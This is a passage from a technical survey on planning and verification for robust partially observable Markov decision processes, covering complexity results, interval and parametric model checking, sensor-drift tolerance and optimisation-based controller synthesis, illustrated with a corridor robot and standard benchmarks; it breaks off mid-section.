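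Sensor uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose the agent observes either the exact state or nothing, with a probability that depends on the state. Planning for k steps is then NP-complete with one model and PSPACE-complete with several models that differ only in these probabilities. But if the probability of observing the state is the same for all states within a model, and above zero in every model, the problem stays in NP. More information never hurts the agent in that case, so the worst model is the one with the lowest probability, just as the worst corridor sensor is the one with accuracy 0.75.

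### Controllers with fixed memory

Planning is also decidable when the controller has limited memory, even if the run continues indefinitely. For a deterministic controller of a given size, the problem is in NP, because a program can check a proposed controller by solving linear equations. Randomised controllers of the same size can do better, but finding the best one is harder.

*On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) proves that finding the best randomised controller is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for the simplest kind, a single distribution over actions that the agent uses at every step. The proof starts from a network in which lines join some of the points, and the problem of finding the largest group of points with no line between any two. In the corresponding model, the agent picks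 a point at each step and is penalised if it equals the previous pick or is joined to it. An agent that chooses evenly among k unconnected points is penalised only when it picks the same point twice in a row, which happens with probability 1/k. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, no distribution has a lower penalty than this when k is as large as possible. The lowest penalty therefore determines the size of the largest group.

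The second result of Vlassis and colleagues explains why the usual way of showing that a problem is in NP fails here. They construct a model in which the lowest possible cost is a known multiple of (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)², for whole numbers c₁, …, cₙ. Comparing that cost with a threshold amounts to deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number, which can be hard because the two sides may agree to a great many digits. The best controller may also have irrational probabilities, which a program can't write down as a finite certificate. They show that the problem is in PSPACE and note that proving it is in NP would settle long-standing questions about such sums.

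Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, show that when the requirement is to reach a goal with probability at least λ, the problem's exact complexity class is the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). This class lies between NP and PSPACE and contains the problems that can be translated into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Their proof concerns the equivalent problem for parametric Markov chains. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists the result even for chains without cycles. Requiring the controller to give every action a positive probability, as Suilen and colleagues do, does not put the problem in an easier class.

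A second theorem by Junges and colleagues implies a bound for uncertain POMDPs. It covers the problem of finding parameter values that meet a requirement against every choice an opponent can make. In an uncertain POMDP, the parameters are the controller's action and memory-update probabilities, and the opponent is nature, which picks corners of a rectangular polytope. If the input lists these corners, and nature sees the state and the controller's memory and may choose again at each step, then finding a robust controller of fixed size is also in ∃ℝ. Uncertainty of this kind therefore does not move the problem into a higher complexity class.

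For a finite list of models, giving the agent more memory can make the problem easier. Bovy and colleagues consider controllers for k steps whose rules may change with time. With one model, the best such controller is deterministic, so the problem is NP-complete. With several models it becomes ∃ℝ-complete, because the agent has to randomise but may be unable to remember earlier random choices. If the agent is blind and has at least n memory nodes for n models, the problem is again NP-complete, because the agent can pick one of n action sequences at the start and remember which one it picked. If the number of nodes is only guaranteed to be some smaller fraction of n, even 99%, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete.

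### Winning with probability 1

Some engineers need a requirement to hold with probability 1, not just 0.8. This problem has two versions. An agent wins almost surely if one policy succeeds with probability 1, and wins limit-surely if it has policies with success probabilities as close to 1 as desired. The corridor robot can win limit-surely with policies that take more and more readings before following the majority. It can't win almost surely, because it has to act after a finite number of readings, and those may all be wrong.

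Almost-sure questions are often easier because they depend mainly on which transitions are possible. A run that violates a safety requirement does so after finitely many steps, and every possible finite sequence of steps has positive probability. Staying safe with probability 1 therefore means that no possible sequence of steps leads to a bad state. To ensure this, the agent only needs to track the set of states it might be in. A model with |S| states has at most 2^|S| such sets, so an algorithm can examine them all in exponential time.

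With a threshold such as 0.9, the agent may take some risks, so the algorithm has to consider how large they are and deal with infinitely many possible beliefs instead of finitely many sets. The earlier reduction has to be changed, because an agent that never plays *stop* never enters the dead end. The automaton built from Post's puzzle eventually halts on its own, so one can call a run unsafe if the first copy rejects or the second accepts, and let the agent play an infinite sequence of pairs. The agent can then stay safe with probability 1/4 exactly when an infinite version of the puzzle has a solution, and that version is also undecidable.

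In August 2026 Latha and colleagues worked out the corresponding results for uncertain POMDPs with rectangular polytopes and changing probabilities, using their translations to and from partially observable stochastic games. Both translations take polynomial time. The game built from an uncertain POMDP has a size linear in that of the model, including the list of corners that serve as nature's moves. (An interval set may have exponentially many corners, so writing out this list can be the expensive part.)

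The translation in the other direction merges each of nature's positions with the dummy state before it. The merged state's uncertainty set is the polytope spanned by the distributions nature could choose. The models also differ when nature does not see the state. In the uncertain POMDP, nature then chooses a distribution for each state it considers possible, while in the usual kind of game it makes a single move for all of them. A chain of extra positions resolves this difference by letting nature choose for one possible state after another, with only the choice for the true state taking effect.

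Known results about games carry over through the translations. The table also includes Büchi requirements (infinitely many visits to a target) and co-Büchi requirements (only finitely many visits to a bad state).

| Requirement | Almost surely, if nature sees the state | Almost surely, if nature does not | Limit-surely | With probability at least λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
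| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | open | undecidable | undecidable |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | open | undecidable | undecidable |
| Co-Büchi | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

If the requirement must hold on every possible run, not just with probability 1, all four problems are EXPTIME-complete. When both players see the state, the almost-sure problems can be solved in at most quadratic time. Reachability becomes undecidable when almost-sure is relaxed to limit-sure, because the automaton built in the amplification argument can have value 1 even though no word achieves that value.

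Latha and colleagues take up the two open entries from a 2013 survey of stochastic games. These entries concern uncertainty sets that let nature remove a transition altogether, so they matter less for the models in the earlier sections, most of which are graph-preserving. In an ordinary POMDP, if an agent can satisfy a reachability or Büchi requirement almost surely, it can do so with a policy that depends only on the set of states it might be in. Nature cannot change these sets in a graph-preserving model because it cannot add or remove transitions. Every transition in a graph-preserving polytope also has a probability above some positive minimum, so nature cannot delay the agent forever. The same policy therefore wins against every choice nature makes, and the engineer can check whether one exists using the nominal model alone.

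### What the barriers leave possible

A program can find good policies even though the problem is undecidable. If some policy in an ordinary POMDP reaches the goal with probability above λ, then it does so within some finite number of steps with probability above λ. A program that solves the problem for 1, 2, 3 and more steps will eventually find such a policy, and the same holds for a finite list of models. But if no such policy exists, the program may run forever. Its results are lower bounds that approach the true value, but there is no general way to tell how close they are.

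An algorithm can also compute upper bounds, for example by solving the robust MDP in which the agent sees the state, but these bounds may stay far above the true value. No algorithm can produce upper bounds that always converge to the true value, because combining them with the lower bounds would give the approximation that Condon and Lipton ruled out.

With discounted rewards, both bounds do converge, but they can take many steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, the truncation error takes 90 steps to fall below 1% of the largest possible total reward. The exact algorithm of Brice and colleagues reached 7 steps in its experiments. Stronger assumptions about the sensors can also help. Bovy and colleagues cite results that reachability becomes decidable in ordinary POMDPs if every state has some chance of being revealed, although planning for k steps remains PSPACE-hard.

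For long runs with many states, fixed memory is usually the practical choice. Since an exact search for the best controller involves large systems of polynomial inequalities, Suilen and colleagues replace it with a sequence of easier problems. Their method is sound but incomplete. Any controller it returns meets the specification under every admissible probability, but a suitable controller may still exist when it returns nothing. The search can use shortcuts as long as a separate, reliable check confirms the controller it finds.

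## How is a given controller checked against every admissible model?

Checking a given finite-state controller is much easier than finding one. The controller determines how the agent acts, so only the model's probabilities remain uncertain. When each probability lies in a known interval and may change during the run, computing the worst case takes polynomial time. If the probabilities stay fixed, the same computation gives a safe bound, and most of the work goes into tightening it.

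### From controller to interval Markov chain

The verifier first pairs every state s of the model with every memory node n of the controller. From (s, n), the controller draws an action a, the model moves to a state s′ with a probability in the interval for (s, a, s′), and the controller updates its node. The result is an interval Markov chain, a process whose transition probabilities lie in intervals and which leaves no decisions to the agent. The calculation can use the true state instead of beliefs because the verifier does not choose actions and the controller still responds only to observations.

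Exact and uncertain probabilities need separate steps in the Markov chain being checked. Suppose an action leads to state A or B with probability exactly 1/2 each, and a sensor with an accuracy between 0.75 and 0.90 then reports the state. If the verifier merges the two events, "A with a correct reading" gets the interval [0.375, 0.45] and "A with a wrong reading" gets [0.05, 0.125]. Nature could then pick both lower bounds and reach A with probability 0.425, although the model fixes that probability at 1/2. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues prevent this with a two-step interval Markov chain. The first step moves the state, and the second draws the reading and updates the memory node. The controller's random choices need a separate step for the same reason.

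### Computing the worst value

For a reachability specification, robust value iteration computes the controller's robust value by repeated updates. Write q for a pair of state and node, and 𝒫(q) for the distributions that nature can choose there. Every target pair has the value 1, every pair that cannot reach the target has the value 0, and all others start at 0. The update is

xₖ₊₁(q) = min over P in 𝒫(q) of Σ P(q′) · xₖ(q′)

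where the sum runs over the successors q′ of q. After k updates, xₖ(q) is the worst-case probability of reaching the target from q within k steps. It can never exceed the robust value, so the verifier can stop and accept the controller as soon as the value at the start reaches λ. In a small robot example from the PRISM slides, the values at the start are 0.39, 0.436 and 0.4504 after one, two and three updates, and after ten they are within 0.00002 of the limit, 0.46.

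Each update requires finding the worst distribution for the current values. This problem is a linear program (its dual form is useful for computing controllers), but a greedy method is faster for intervals. It gives every successor its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability in order of increasing value, filling each successor up to its upper bound before moving to the next.

For example, three successors might have values 1, 0.5 and 0 and probability intervals [0.2, 0.6], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.4]. The lower bounds add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to assign. The successor with value 0 gets another 0.3, which brings it to its upper bound, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the successor with value 0.5. The worst-case distribution is therefore (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and its expected value is 0.2 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.4. Sorting is the slowest step, so an update with m successors takes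 on the order of m log m operations.

Policy iteration is an alternative that computes exact values. It fixes a choice for nature, solves the resulting Markov chain as a system of linear equations, improves nature's choice with the same greedy step, and repeats until that choice stops changing. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, studied it for discounted costs and sets in which each probability in a distribution may deviate from its estimate by up to the same amount. They proved that for a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the number of states and does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have.

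For a requirement with an upper limit, such as a risk of at most 0.01, nature now maximises the risk. The iteration approaches this maximum from below, so stopping early would underestimate it. A reliable check also needs a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases.

If some intervals include zero, such a sequence may get stuck at a wrong value. In the earlier example, the agent can repeat an action forever, and each attempt reaches the goal with a probability between 0 and 0.1. The worst value must satisfy x = min [p + (1 − p)x] over these p, but every x from 0 to 1 does, because nature can choose p = 0. A sequence that starts at 1 therefore stays there, although the true worst value is 0. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues solve this in *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) by merging each set of states in which nature can trap the process into one state, and adding a transition from that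 state to a dead end. The equations then have a single solution, and the check also works for models that are not graph-preserving.

### The corridor controller

The corridor robot must succeed with probability at least 0.8, and acting on a single reading guarantees only 0.75. A better controller takes readings until two agree, which requires at most three readings, and then acts on the two that agree. It needs four memory nodes: no reading yet, one "clear", one "blocked", and one of each.

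The accuracy of each look lies in [0.75, 0.90]. A correct reading always leads to a higher value than a wrong one, so nature chooses 0.75 every time. The verifier can calculate the values backwards from the last look:

- With one reading of each kind, the third look decides, and the value is 0.75.
- After one correct reading, the robot succeeds at once if the second is also correct, and otherwise looks a third time. The value is 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.75 = 0.9375.
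- After one wrong reading, the robot needs two correct ones, so the value is 0.75 · 0.75 = 0.5625.
- At the start, the value is 0.75 · 0.9375 + 0.25 · 0.5625 = 0.84375.

The values are the same for a clear and a blocked corridor, so the controller meets the requirement robustly. It succeeds with the same probability as a controller that takes three readings and follows the majority, but it often skips the third reading.

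### Why the check is conservative

The engineer may also limit the average number of looks the robot takes, for example to 2.4. With a fixed accuracy p, the first two readings disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most 0.375 for accuracies in [0.75, 0.90], so the robot needs at most 2.375 looks on average and meets the limit.

The interval Markov chain gives a different answer. Suppose the corridor is clear. If the first reading is "clear", a wrong second reading forces a third look, so nature lowers the second reading's accuracy to 0.75. If the first reading is "blocked", a correct second reading forces a third look, so nature raises the accuracy to 0.90. The probability of a third look is then 0.75 · 0.25 + 0.25 · 0.90 = 0.4125. This brings the average to 2.4125 looks, so the controller fails the check.

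The robot uses the same sensor in the same corridor both times, so the model represents this as one transition with one unknown probability. Pairing states with memory nodes creates a copy of that transition for each node, and nature can choose a different probability for each copy. The result is correct if the probability can change over time, but only a safe bound if it is fixed.

The bound is exact for fixed probabilities if nature's worst choice is the same in all copies, as it was for the robot's success probability, where nature always chose 0.75. The bound is also exact for any controller with a single memory node on a rectangular set, since there is only one copy. In other cases, the verifier can evaluate the controller on a few admissible models to see how large the gap could be. For the average number of looks, the model with accuracy 0.75 gives 2.375, so the true worst case lies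 between 2.375 and 2.4125.

### Shared parameters

To close the gap, the verifier has to label transitions that share an unknown with the same parameter, which gives a parametric Markov chain. Its parameters can also express dependencies between states, such as the corridor sensor's shared accuracy. This makes the check much harder. Heck and colleagues recall that checking a reachability requirement takes polynomial time for interval Markov chains, but is complete for co-∃ℝ for parametric ones. co-∃ℝ is the counterpart of ∃ℝ in which one has to show that no solution exists (here, no parameter value that violates the requirement).

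For small models, one can write the result as a formula in the parameters. In the corridor, the success probability is 3p² − 2p³ and the average number of looks is 2 + 2p(1 − p), so the worst p is easy to find. With many parameters, the formula can become too long. Even for a simple chain that reaches its target with probability (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), the formula has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) reports that a program could still compute a 4,640-term formula for a circuit model with about 300,000 states in 90 seconds. The survey also covers constraint solvers, which are exact but can handle only a few parameters.

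Parameter lifting avoids the formula by solving a series of interval problems:

1. Give each state its own copy of every parameter, which removes the dependencies.
2. Replace each transition probability with the interval of values it can take.
3. Compute the worst value of the resulting interval Markov chain. If it meets the requirement, so does every parameter value in the region.
4. Otherwise, split the region into smaller ones and repeat the check for each. Testing individual points along the way may reveal a real violation.

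Splitting helps because the copies of a parameter can differ less in a smaller region. In the corridor, one split is enough to prove the limit of 2.4 looks. The worst average is 2 + 0.75 · 0.25 + 0.25 · 0.825 ≈ 2.394 for accuracies in [0.75, 0.825] and about 2.302 for accuracies in [0.825, 0.90]. The procedure finishes unless the true worst value equals the threshold.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters when the dependencies matter. Heck and colleagues raised this limit considerably by transforming the chain first. In their example, the only path to the target has probability p · (1 − p) · q, with p in [0.3, 0.6] and q in [0.6, 0.7]. Its true maximum is 0.175, but treating the two occurrences of p as independent gives a bound of 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294. Without the transformation,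 proving that the probability stays below 0.2 takes at least six interval Markov chains. Their "big-step" transformation merges the two transitions that use p into one with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so a single interval Markov chain gives the true maximum of 0.175.

The original parameter lifting method cannot handle a transition like p(1 − p), because it considers only the ends of each parameter's interval and this function peaks in between. Heck and colleagues compute the full range of each function instead. Their method takes about 1.5 times as long as the original on average when neither uses the transformation, but the transformation usually more than makes up for this. On one benchmark with 100 parameters, it finished in two seconds without splitting the region at all. Without the transformation, the method ran out of time at five parameters. (The parameters in this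 benchmark are a controller's action probabilities instead of nature's choices, which makes no difference to the computation.)

If the uncertainty set is a finite list of models, the verifier can check the controller on each one. For long lists, Heck and colleagues encode the choice of model in parameters that can only be 0 or 1. They tested this on a power-management system with two continuous parameters and 16 binary ones, which give 65,536 parametric chains. Checking them together took 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds one by one.

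### Tools

Storm, an open-source model checker, is the main program for parameter lifting. Heck and colleagues built their method into Storm and improved its robust value iteration for interval Markov chains. PRISM also accepts intervals in Markov chains and MDPs, and can compute the formula for a parametric chain. IntervalMDP.jl is a Julia package that specialises in value iteration for interval models.

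Users may still have to prepare the model themselves. Kraske and colleagues built the pairs of states and memory nodes in Julia, then passed the result to Storm for the fixed version and to IntervalMDP.jl for the changing one. Parameter lifting in Storm 1.9.0 did not directly support discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, so they had to leave one of their case studies out of the fixed version.

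### How far may the sensor drift?

An engineer without reliable intervals can solve the inverse problem and find how much sensor drift a controller tolerates. Kraske and colleagues let the controller's value fall by at most Δ from its nominal level. They look for the largest δ such that the loss stays within Δ whenever each observation probability changes by up to δ, the probabilities still sum to one, and no previously impossible reading becomes possible. Because the same δ applies to all readings, the engineer can't learn from it which reading matters most.

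In the sticky version, nature picks one altered sensor for the whole run. In the non-sticky version, the alteration may depend on the entire history, so the tolerable δ is never larger than in the sticky version. An engineer can therefore use the non-sticky δ as a cautious estimate of the sticky one.

A run without a time limit has infinitely many possible histories, but in each state nature's choice needs to depend only on the memory node. If two histories lead to the same state and node, the controller will behave identically from then on. Nature also has the same alterations available and the same rewards to minimise, so a choice that is worst after one history is also worst after the other. Kraske and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of remaining steps and use discounting to extend it to infinite runs. The non-sticky problem therefore reduces to the interval Markov chain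 with two steps per move.

The Robust Interval Search algorithm uses the fact that a larger δ can only make the worst case worse. It keeps one value of δ that passes the check and one that fails, and repeatedly tests their midpoint, halving the gap each time. Reaching a precision of 10⁻⁷ takes 24 halvings. The non-sticky version runs robust value iteration at each midpoint and takes polynomial time if the inner check is exact. The sticky version uses parameter lifting, which may take exponential time.

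For the corridor controller, both versions give the same answer. Its success probability falls to 0.8 when the sensor's accuracy is about 0.713, so the accuracy can drift by 0.137 from a nominal 0.85. For the policy that acts on one reading, it can drift by only 0.05.

The sticky and non-sticky versions give different results for a rover that must decide whether to cross a patch of sand. The rover can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. It measures grain size first, then texture. If the grains are large and angular, the worst texture reading for the rover is "smooth" after a correct size reading but "angular" after a wrong one. The sticky version fixes the sensor's behaviour, so the sensor cannot favour both readings. With δ = 0.1, the worst-case value is 0.8521 in the sticky version and 0.8466 in the non-sticky one. If a 10% loss is allowed, the tolerable drift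 is 0.1078 and 0.1006 respectively.

This gap is small, and on three standard benchmarks Kraske and colleagues found practically none. For each setting, they sampled at least 100,000 fixed sensors at the limits of the permitted drift, and the worst of these reduced the policy's value as much as the history-dependent worst case did, up to rounding. The effect of drift varies greatly between the benchmarks. In the Tiger problem, where an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, a drift of just 0.015 can reduce the policy's value by a quarter. In a version of the rock-sampling problem with a 5 × 5 grid, no amount of drift reduces it by more than 35%.

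The sticky version takes much longer to solve. The table shows the time needed to find the tolerable δ for a 10% loss.

| Problem | Model states | Memory nodes | Non-sticky | Sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock sampling, 3 × 3 | 73 | 13 | 1.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Rock sampling, 5 × 5 | 801 | 21 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| Rock sampling, 7 × 7 | 6,273 | 30 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| Rock sampling, 8 × 8 | 16,385 | 47 | 1,844 s | not reported |
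| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 16 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 26 | 0.013 s | out of memory |

The comparison is rough because the sticky runs cover 35 steps while the non-sticky rock-sampling runs have no time limit, and the sticky times include only Storm's share of the work. The largest non-sticky problem has an interval Markov chain with 1.5 million states. For the sticky version, the number of parameters that affect the result matters more than the number of states. Storm reduced the 43,008 parameters of the 7 × 7 rock-sampling problem to two, while the six-step Tiger problem kept ten and exceeded the 23-gigabyte memory limit.

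An engineer can also use the tolerable drift to choose between controllers that look equally good in their nominal models. Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting machine parts, one designed for a measuring device with 99% accuracy and the other for a device with 90.2%. Each lets through about one in 100 defective parts under its own nominal model. The policy designed for the less accurate device tolerates much more measurement error for the same permitted rate of defective parts, until that rate approaches one half.

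## How does finding a robust controller become an optimisation problem?

Verification starts from a controller whose action probabilities are all known. To find a controller, one can treat those probabilities as unknowns, write down the same conditions on the robust value, and have a solver choose the probabilities so that the value reaches the threshold. The designer has to fix the number of memory nodes first, because otherwise the number of unknowns would be unbounded.

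### Controllers as parameters

Junges and colleagues work this out for ordinary POMDPs. Suppose the controller is in node n and picks action a with unknown probability p. The action leads from state s to s′ with probability 0.6, and the controller then stays in node n with unknown probability q. The pair (s, n) therefore moves to (s′, n) through this action with probability 0.6 · p · q. Repeating this for all pairs of states and nodes gives a parametric Markov chain. The last action and the last node in each list need no parameter, since each gets the remaining probability.

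Each assignment of valid probabilities to the parameters describes a controller of the chosen size, and vice versa. So a program that finds parameter values for which the chain meets a specification has found a controller.

States that look the same to the agent share parameters in the chain. Jansen and colleagues give a small chain in which the only path to the target has the probabilities x, 1 − x and x. One can read it as a robot that must turn left, then right, then left at three junctions that look alike. A robot without memory turns left with the same probability x at each junction, so it succeeds with probability x²(1 − x). The best choice is x = 2/3, which gives 4/27 (about 0.15). If the robot could tell the junctions apart, each would have its own parameter and the robot could succeed every time.

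### Memory as part of the state

Two memory nodes are enough for this robot. It turns left in node 1, turns right in node 2, and switches nodes after every turn.

To find such a controller, Junges and colleagues first build the memory into the model, using the pairs of states and nodes described earlier. The agent observes both the reading and the node. Each action in the enlarged model is a pair (a, n′) of an original action and a next node. A memoryless policy on this model assigns one probability r to each pair, in place of the product p · q. Summing r over all next nodes gives p, and dividing r by p gives q. The enlarged model therefore allows the same controllers with one fewer multiplication of unknowns.

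This substitution works only if the memory update may depend on the action. Some definitions of a finite-state controller do not allow this, so the same q has to appear with every action, a constraint that independent values of r cannot express.

Extra memory adds parameters faster than it adds states. With k memory nodes, the controller distributes probability over k|A| pairs for each observation and node, which leaves k|A| − 1 free parameters. The total, |Z| · k · (k|A| − 1), grows quadratically in k. For the robot at the junctions, a second node raises the number of parameters from one to six. In a grid problem with 17 states, Junges and colleagues count 3 parameters for one node, 15 for two, 63 for four and 255 for eight.

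A designer can reduce the number of parameters by restricting how the memory changes. Junges and colleagues try a counter, which can only stay at its current node or advance to the next. With two memory nodes, this reduces the number of parameters for a network model from 1,783 to 1,168, but the search can no longer find controllers that need to return to an earlier node, such as the one that alternates between left and right.

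### The robust program

In an uncertain POMDP, the chain has unknowns of two kinds. The solver may choose the controller's probabilities, but the result has to hold for every choice of the model's probabilities. For a specification that requires reaching a target set T with probability at least λ, this becomes an optimisation problem. From here on, the memory is part of the state s. The program has a value variable v(s) for each state and a policy variable σ(s, a) for each state and action. Suilen and colleagues maximise or minimise any suitable objective, for example v(s₀), subject to the following constraints:

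1. v(s₀) ≥ λ
2. v(s) = 1 if s is in T, and v(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to T
3. Σₐ σ(s, a) = 1, and every σ(s, a) is positive
4. σ(s, a) = σ(s′, a) for every action a, whenever O(s) = O(s′)
5. v(s) ≤ Σₐ σ(s, a) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) for every other state s and every P in 𝒫, where the inner sum runs over the successors s′

The first constraint is the specification, and the second sets the values that are known in advance. (The original program leaves it implicit that hopeless states have the value 0.) The third makes σ a valid policy. The fourth makes states with the same observation share their action probabilities. Without it, the solver could choose a different turn at each of the three junctions, and the program would describe an agent that can see the state.

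The last constraint, the value constraint, requires each state's value to be at most the average value of its successors. It is an inequality because the average depends on P, and v(s) must not exceed the average for any possible P. Each v(s) is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case probability of success, and if v(s₀) is at least λ, the controller robustly satisfies the specification. For an expected-cost specification, the values are upper bounds on the cost, so the inequality is reversed and the cost of each action is added on the right.

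This reasoning would fail if probabilities could be zero. Suppose a state has an action *wait* that changes nothing, and the policy chooses it with probability 1. The value constraint then becomes v(s) ≤ v(s), which allows v(s) = 1 even though the agent never reaches the target. The same problem would arise if nature could set every probability of leaving a state to zero. Both convex-optimisation methods therefore require positive action probabilities and a graph-preserving uncertainty set. The states that cannot reach the target are then the same under every policy and every P, so a program can find them in advance and set their values to 0.

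The restriction on the policy barely limits what a controller can achieve. Junges and colleagues prove for ordinary POMDPs that if some controller of a given size succeeds with probability above λ, then so does one of the same size that gives every action a positive probability.

Each pair of state and memory node has its own value constraint, so nature can use different probabilities in different nodes, as in the interval Markov chain. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (2024), Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues prove that the resulting value is a conservative bound on the value when nature must use the same probabilities in every node.

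### Two obstacles

The value constraint is hard for two reasons. It multiplies the policy variable σ(s, a) by the value variable v(s′), and it has to hold for every P in the uncertainty set. A single interval of positive width contains infinitely many probabilities, so the program is semi-infinite, meaning it has infinitely many constraints on finitely many variables.

The products make the problem nonconvex. In a convex problem, every point between two feasible points is also feasible, and a solution at least as good as all nearby ones is the best overall. The constraint w ≤ σ · v violates the first property. It holds when all three numbers are 0 and when all three are 1, but not at the midpoint, where w is 0.5 and σ · v is only 0.25.

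The infinite number of constraints is much less of a problem than the products. If the policy is fixed, the value constraint is linear in v for each P, and the program becomes a robust linear program. Pérez (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that such programs evaluate a fixed memoryless policy in polynomial time if the state is visible, the rewards are discounted and the uncertainty set is a rectangular polytope. This holds even if the polytope is given by its inequalities and has exponentially many corners. The products keep the search for a controller hard even when all probabilities are known. Both convex-optimisation methods therefore approximate the products repeatedly but handle the infinitely many constraints exactly.

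### Listing the corners

For fixed values and a fixed policy, the right-hand side of the value constraint is linear in P. A linear function on a polytope takes its smallest value at a corner, so a constraint that holds at every corner holds everywhere in the polytope. Suilen and colleagues compute the corners with a standard algorithm, the double description method, and write one copy of the constraint for each corner.

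The three successors from the earlier greedy calculation show how this works. Their values are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their probabilities lie in [0.2, 0.6], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.4]. At a corner, at most one probability lies strictly between its bounds, since the other two determine it. There are six such distributions:

| Corner | Expected value |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.45 |
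| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.50 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.65 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.70 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.75 |

The lowest value, 0.4, matches the greedy method's result. That one corner was enough for verification because the successors' values were known. Here they are unknown, so the program needs all six inequalities.

The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successors. If an action has ten successors, each with a probability in [0.055, 0.155], then each corner has four probabilities at the upper bound, five at the lower bound and one at 0.105, which gives 1,260 corners. With twenty successors and comparable intervals, there can be more than 1.8 million. Widening the intervals moves the corners but usually adds few.

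A state with several actions needs even more constraints, because the outcomes of all its actions appear in the same value constraint, which must be copied for every combination of corners. Three actions with six corners each have 18 corners in total but require 6³ = 216 copies.

Suilen and colleagues argue that most benchmark models have few successors per action, which keeps the number of constraints manageable. In their aircraft model, replacing exact probabilities with intervals raised the number of constraints from 214,448 to about 399,000.

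### The dual of one constraint

Cubuktepe and colleagues use linear programming duality to avoid listing the corners. They replace nature's minimisation with a maximisation that has the same result, and let the solver carry it out.

Take one state with a single action. Let xᵢ be the value of successor i, and let nature choose its probability uᵢ between a lower bound ℓᵢ and an upper bound hᵢ. Nature wants to make Σ uᵢxᵢ as small as possible. Now pick any number μ. Because the probabilities sum to one,

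Σ uᵢxᵢ = μ + Σ uᵢ(xᵢ − μ)

If a successor's value is above μ, its term in the last sum is positive and is smallest at the lower bound ℓᵢ. If its value is below μ, the term is negative and is smallest at the upper bound hᵢ. Write eᵢ for the amount by which xᵢ exceeds μ, and fᵢ for the amount by which it falls short, so that at least one of them is zero. Then, whatever nature chooses,

Σ uᵢxᵢ ≥ μ + Σ ℓᵢeᵢ − Σ hᵢfᵢ

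With μ = 0.5, the first of the three successors, which has value 1, exceeds μ by 0.5 and has the lower bound 0.2, so it adds 0.1. The successor with value 0.5 adds nothing. The successor with value 0 falls short by 0.5 and has the upper bound 0.4, so it subtracts 0.2. The bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the worst case that the greedy method found. Other choices of μ also give valid but weaker bounds, such as 0.3 for μ = 0 and 0.35 for μ = 1.

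Some μ always gives the exact worst case. The greedy method usually stops partway through raising one successor's probability. Setting μ to that successor's value turns the inequality above into an equality, because nature's greedy choice puts every other probability at the bound the formula uses. In the example, that value is 0.5.

The solver can therefore treat μ, eᵢ and fᵢ as additional variables, with eᵢ and fᵢ at least zero. Two kinds of linear constraint replace the infinite family:

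- xᵢ ≥ μ + eᵢ − fᵢ for each successor i
- v(s) ≤ μ + Σ ℓᵢeᵢ − Σ hᵢfᵢ

A condition on every admissible distribution has become a condition on one well-chosen μ. If the solver picks a poor μ, v(s) is lower than necessary, but it never exceeds the worst case. (The corresponding constraint printed in Cubuktepe and colleagues has the signs for nature's maximum. A lower bound on the value needs the signs used here.)

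With m successors, this takes 2m + 1 extra variables and m + 1 inequalities, not counting the sign conditions. Ten successors need 21 variables and 11 inequalities instead of 1,260 copies of the constraint. The size of the whole program grows linearly with the number of uncertain transitions. The method also works for polytopes other than intervals, with one multiplier for each inequality that describes the polytope.

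For very small cases, listing the corners is still more compact than using the dual. A look in the corridor has only two outcomes, a correct reading and a wrong one, so the polytope has two corners and needs two inequalities. The dual needs three inequalities and five extra variables. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) compares the two encodings for agents that see the state. It looks for controllers that leave as many actions open as possible while meeting the specification. Both encodings give the same optimum, but their speed depends on the model. Listing the corners can be faster when actions have few successors, and the dual is faster when they have many.

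### Separating choices from uncertain outcomes

The derivation above assumes a state with a single action. If a state has several, nature's probabilities multiply the products σ(s, a) · v(s′) instead of v(s′) alone. Duality would still hold for any fixed policy and values, but the products would appear in the new constraints, making them nonlinear. Merging the agent's random choice and nature's choice into one interval per successor would avoid this, but would also let nature pick distributions that the model rules out.

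Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore convert the model into a simple uncertain POMDP, and they describe their dualisation as exact only for such models. In a simple model, each state has at most two actions, and if it has two, each leads to a known successor. Every state is thus either a choice state, where the agent chooses between two actions with known successors, or an outcome state, where it has only one action and the successor may be uncertain.

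The conversion, which comes from Junges and colleagues, has two steps:

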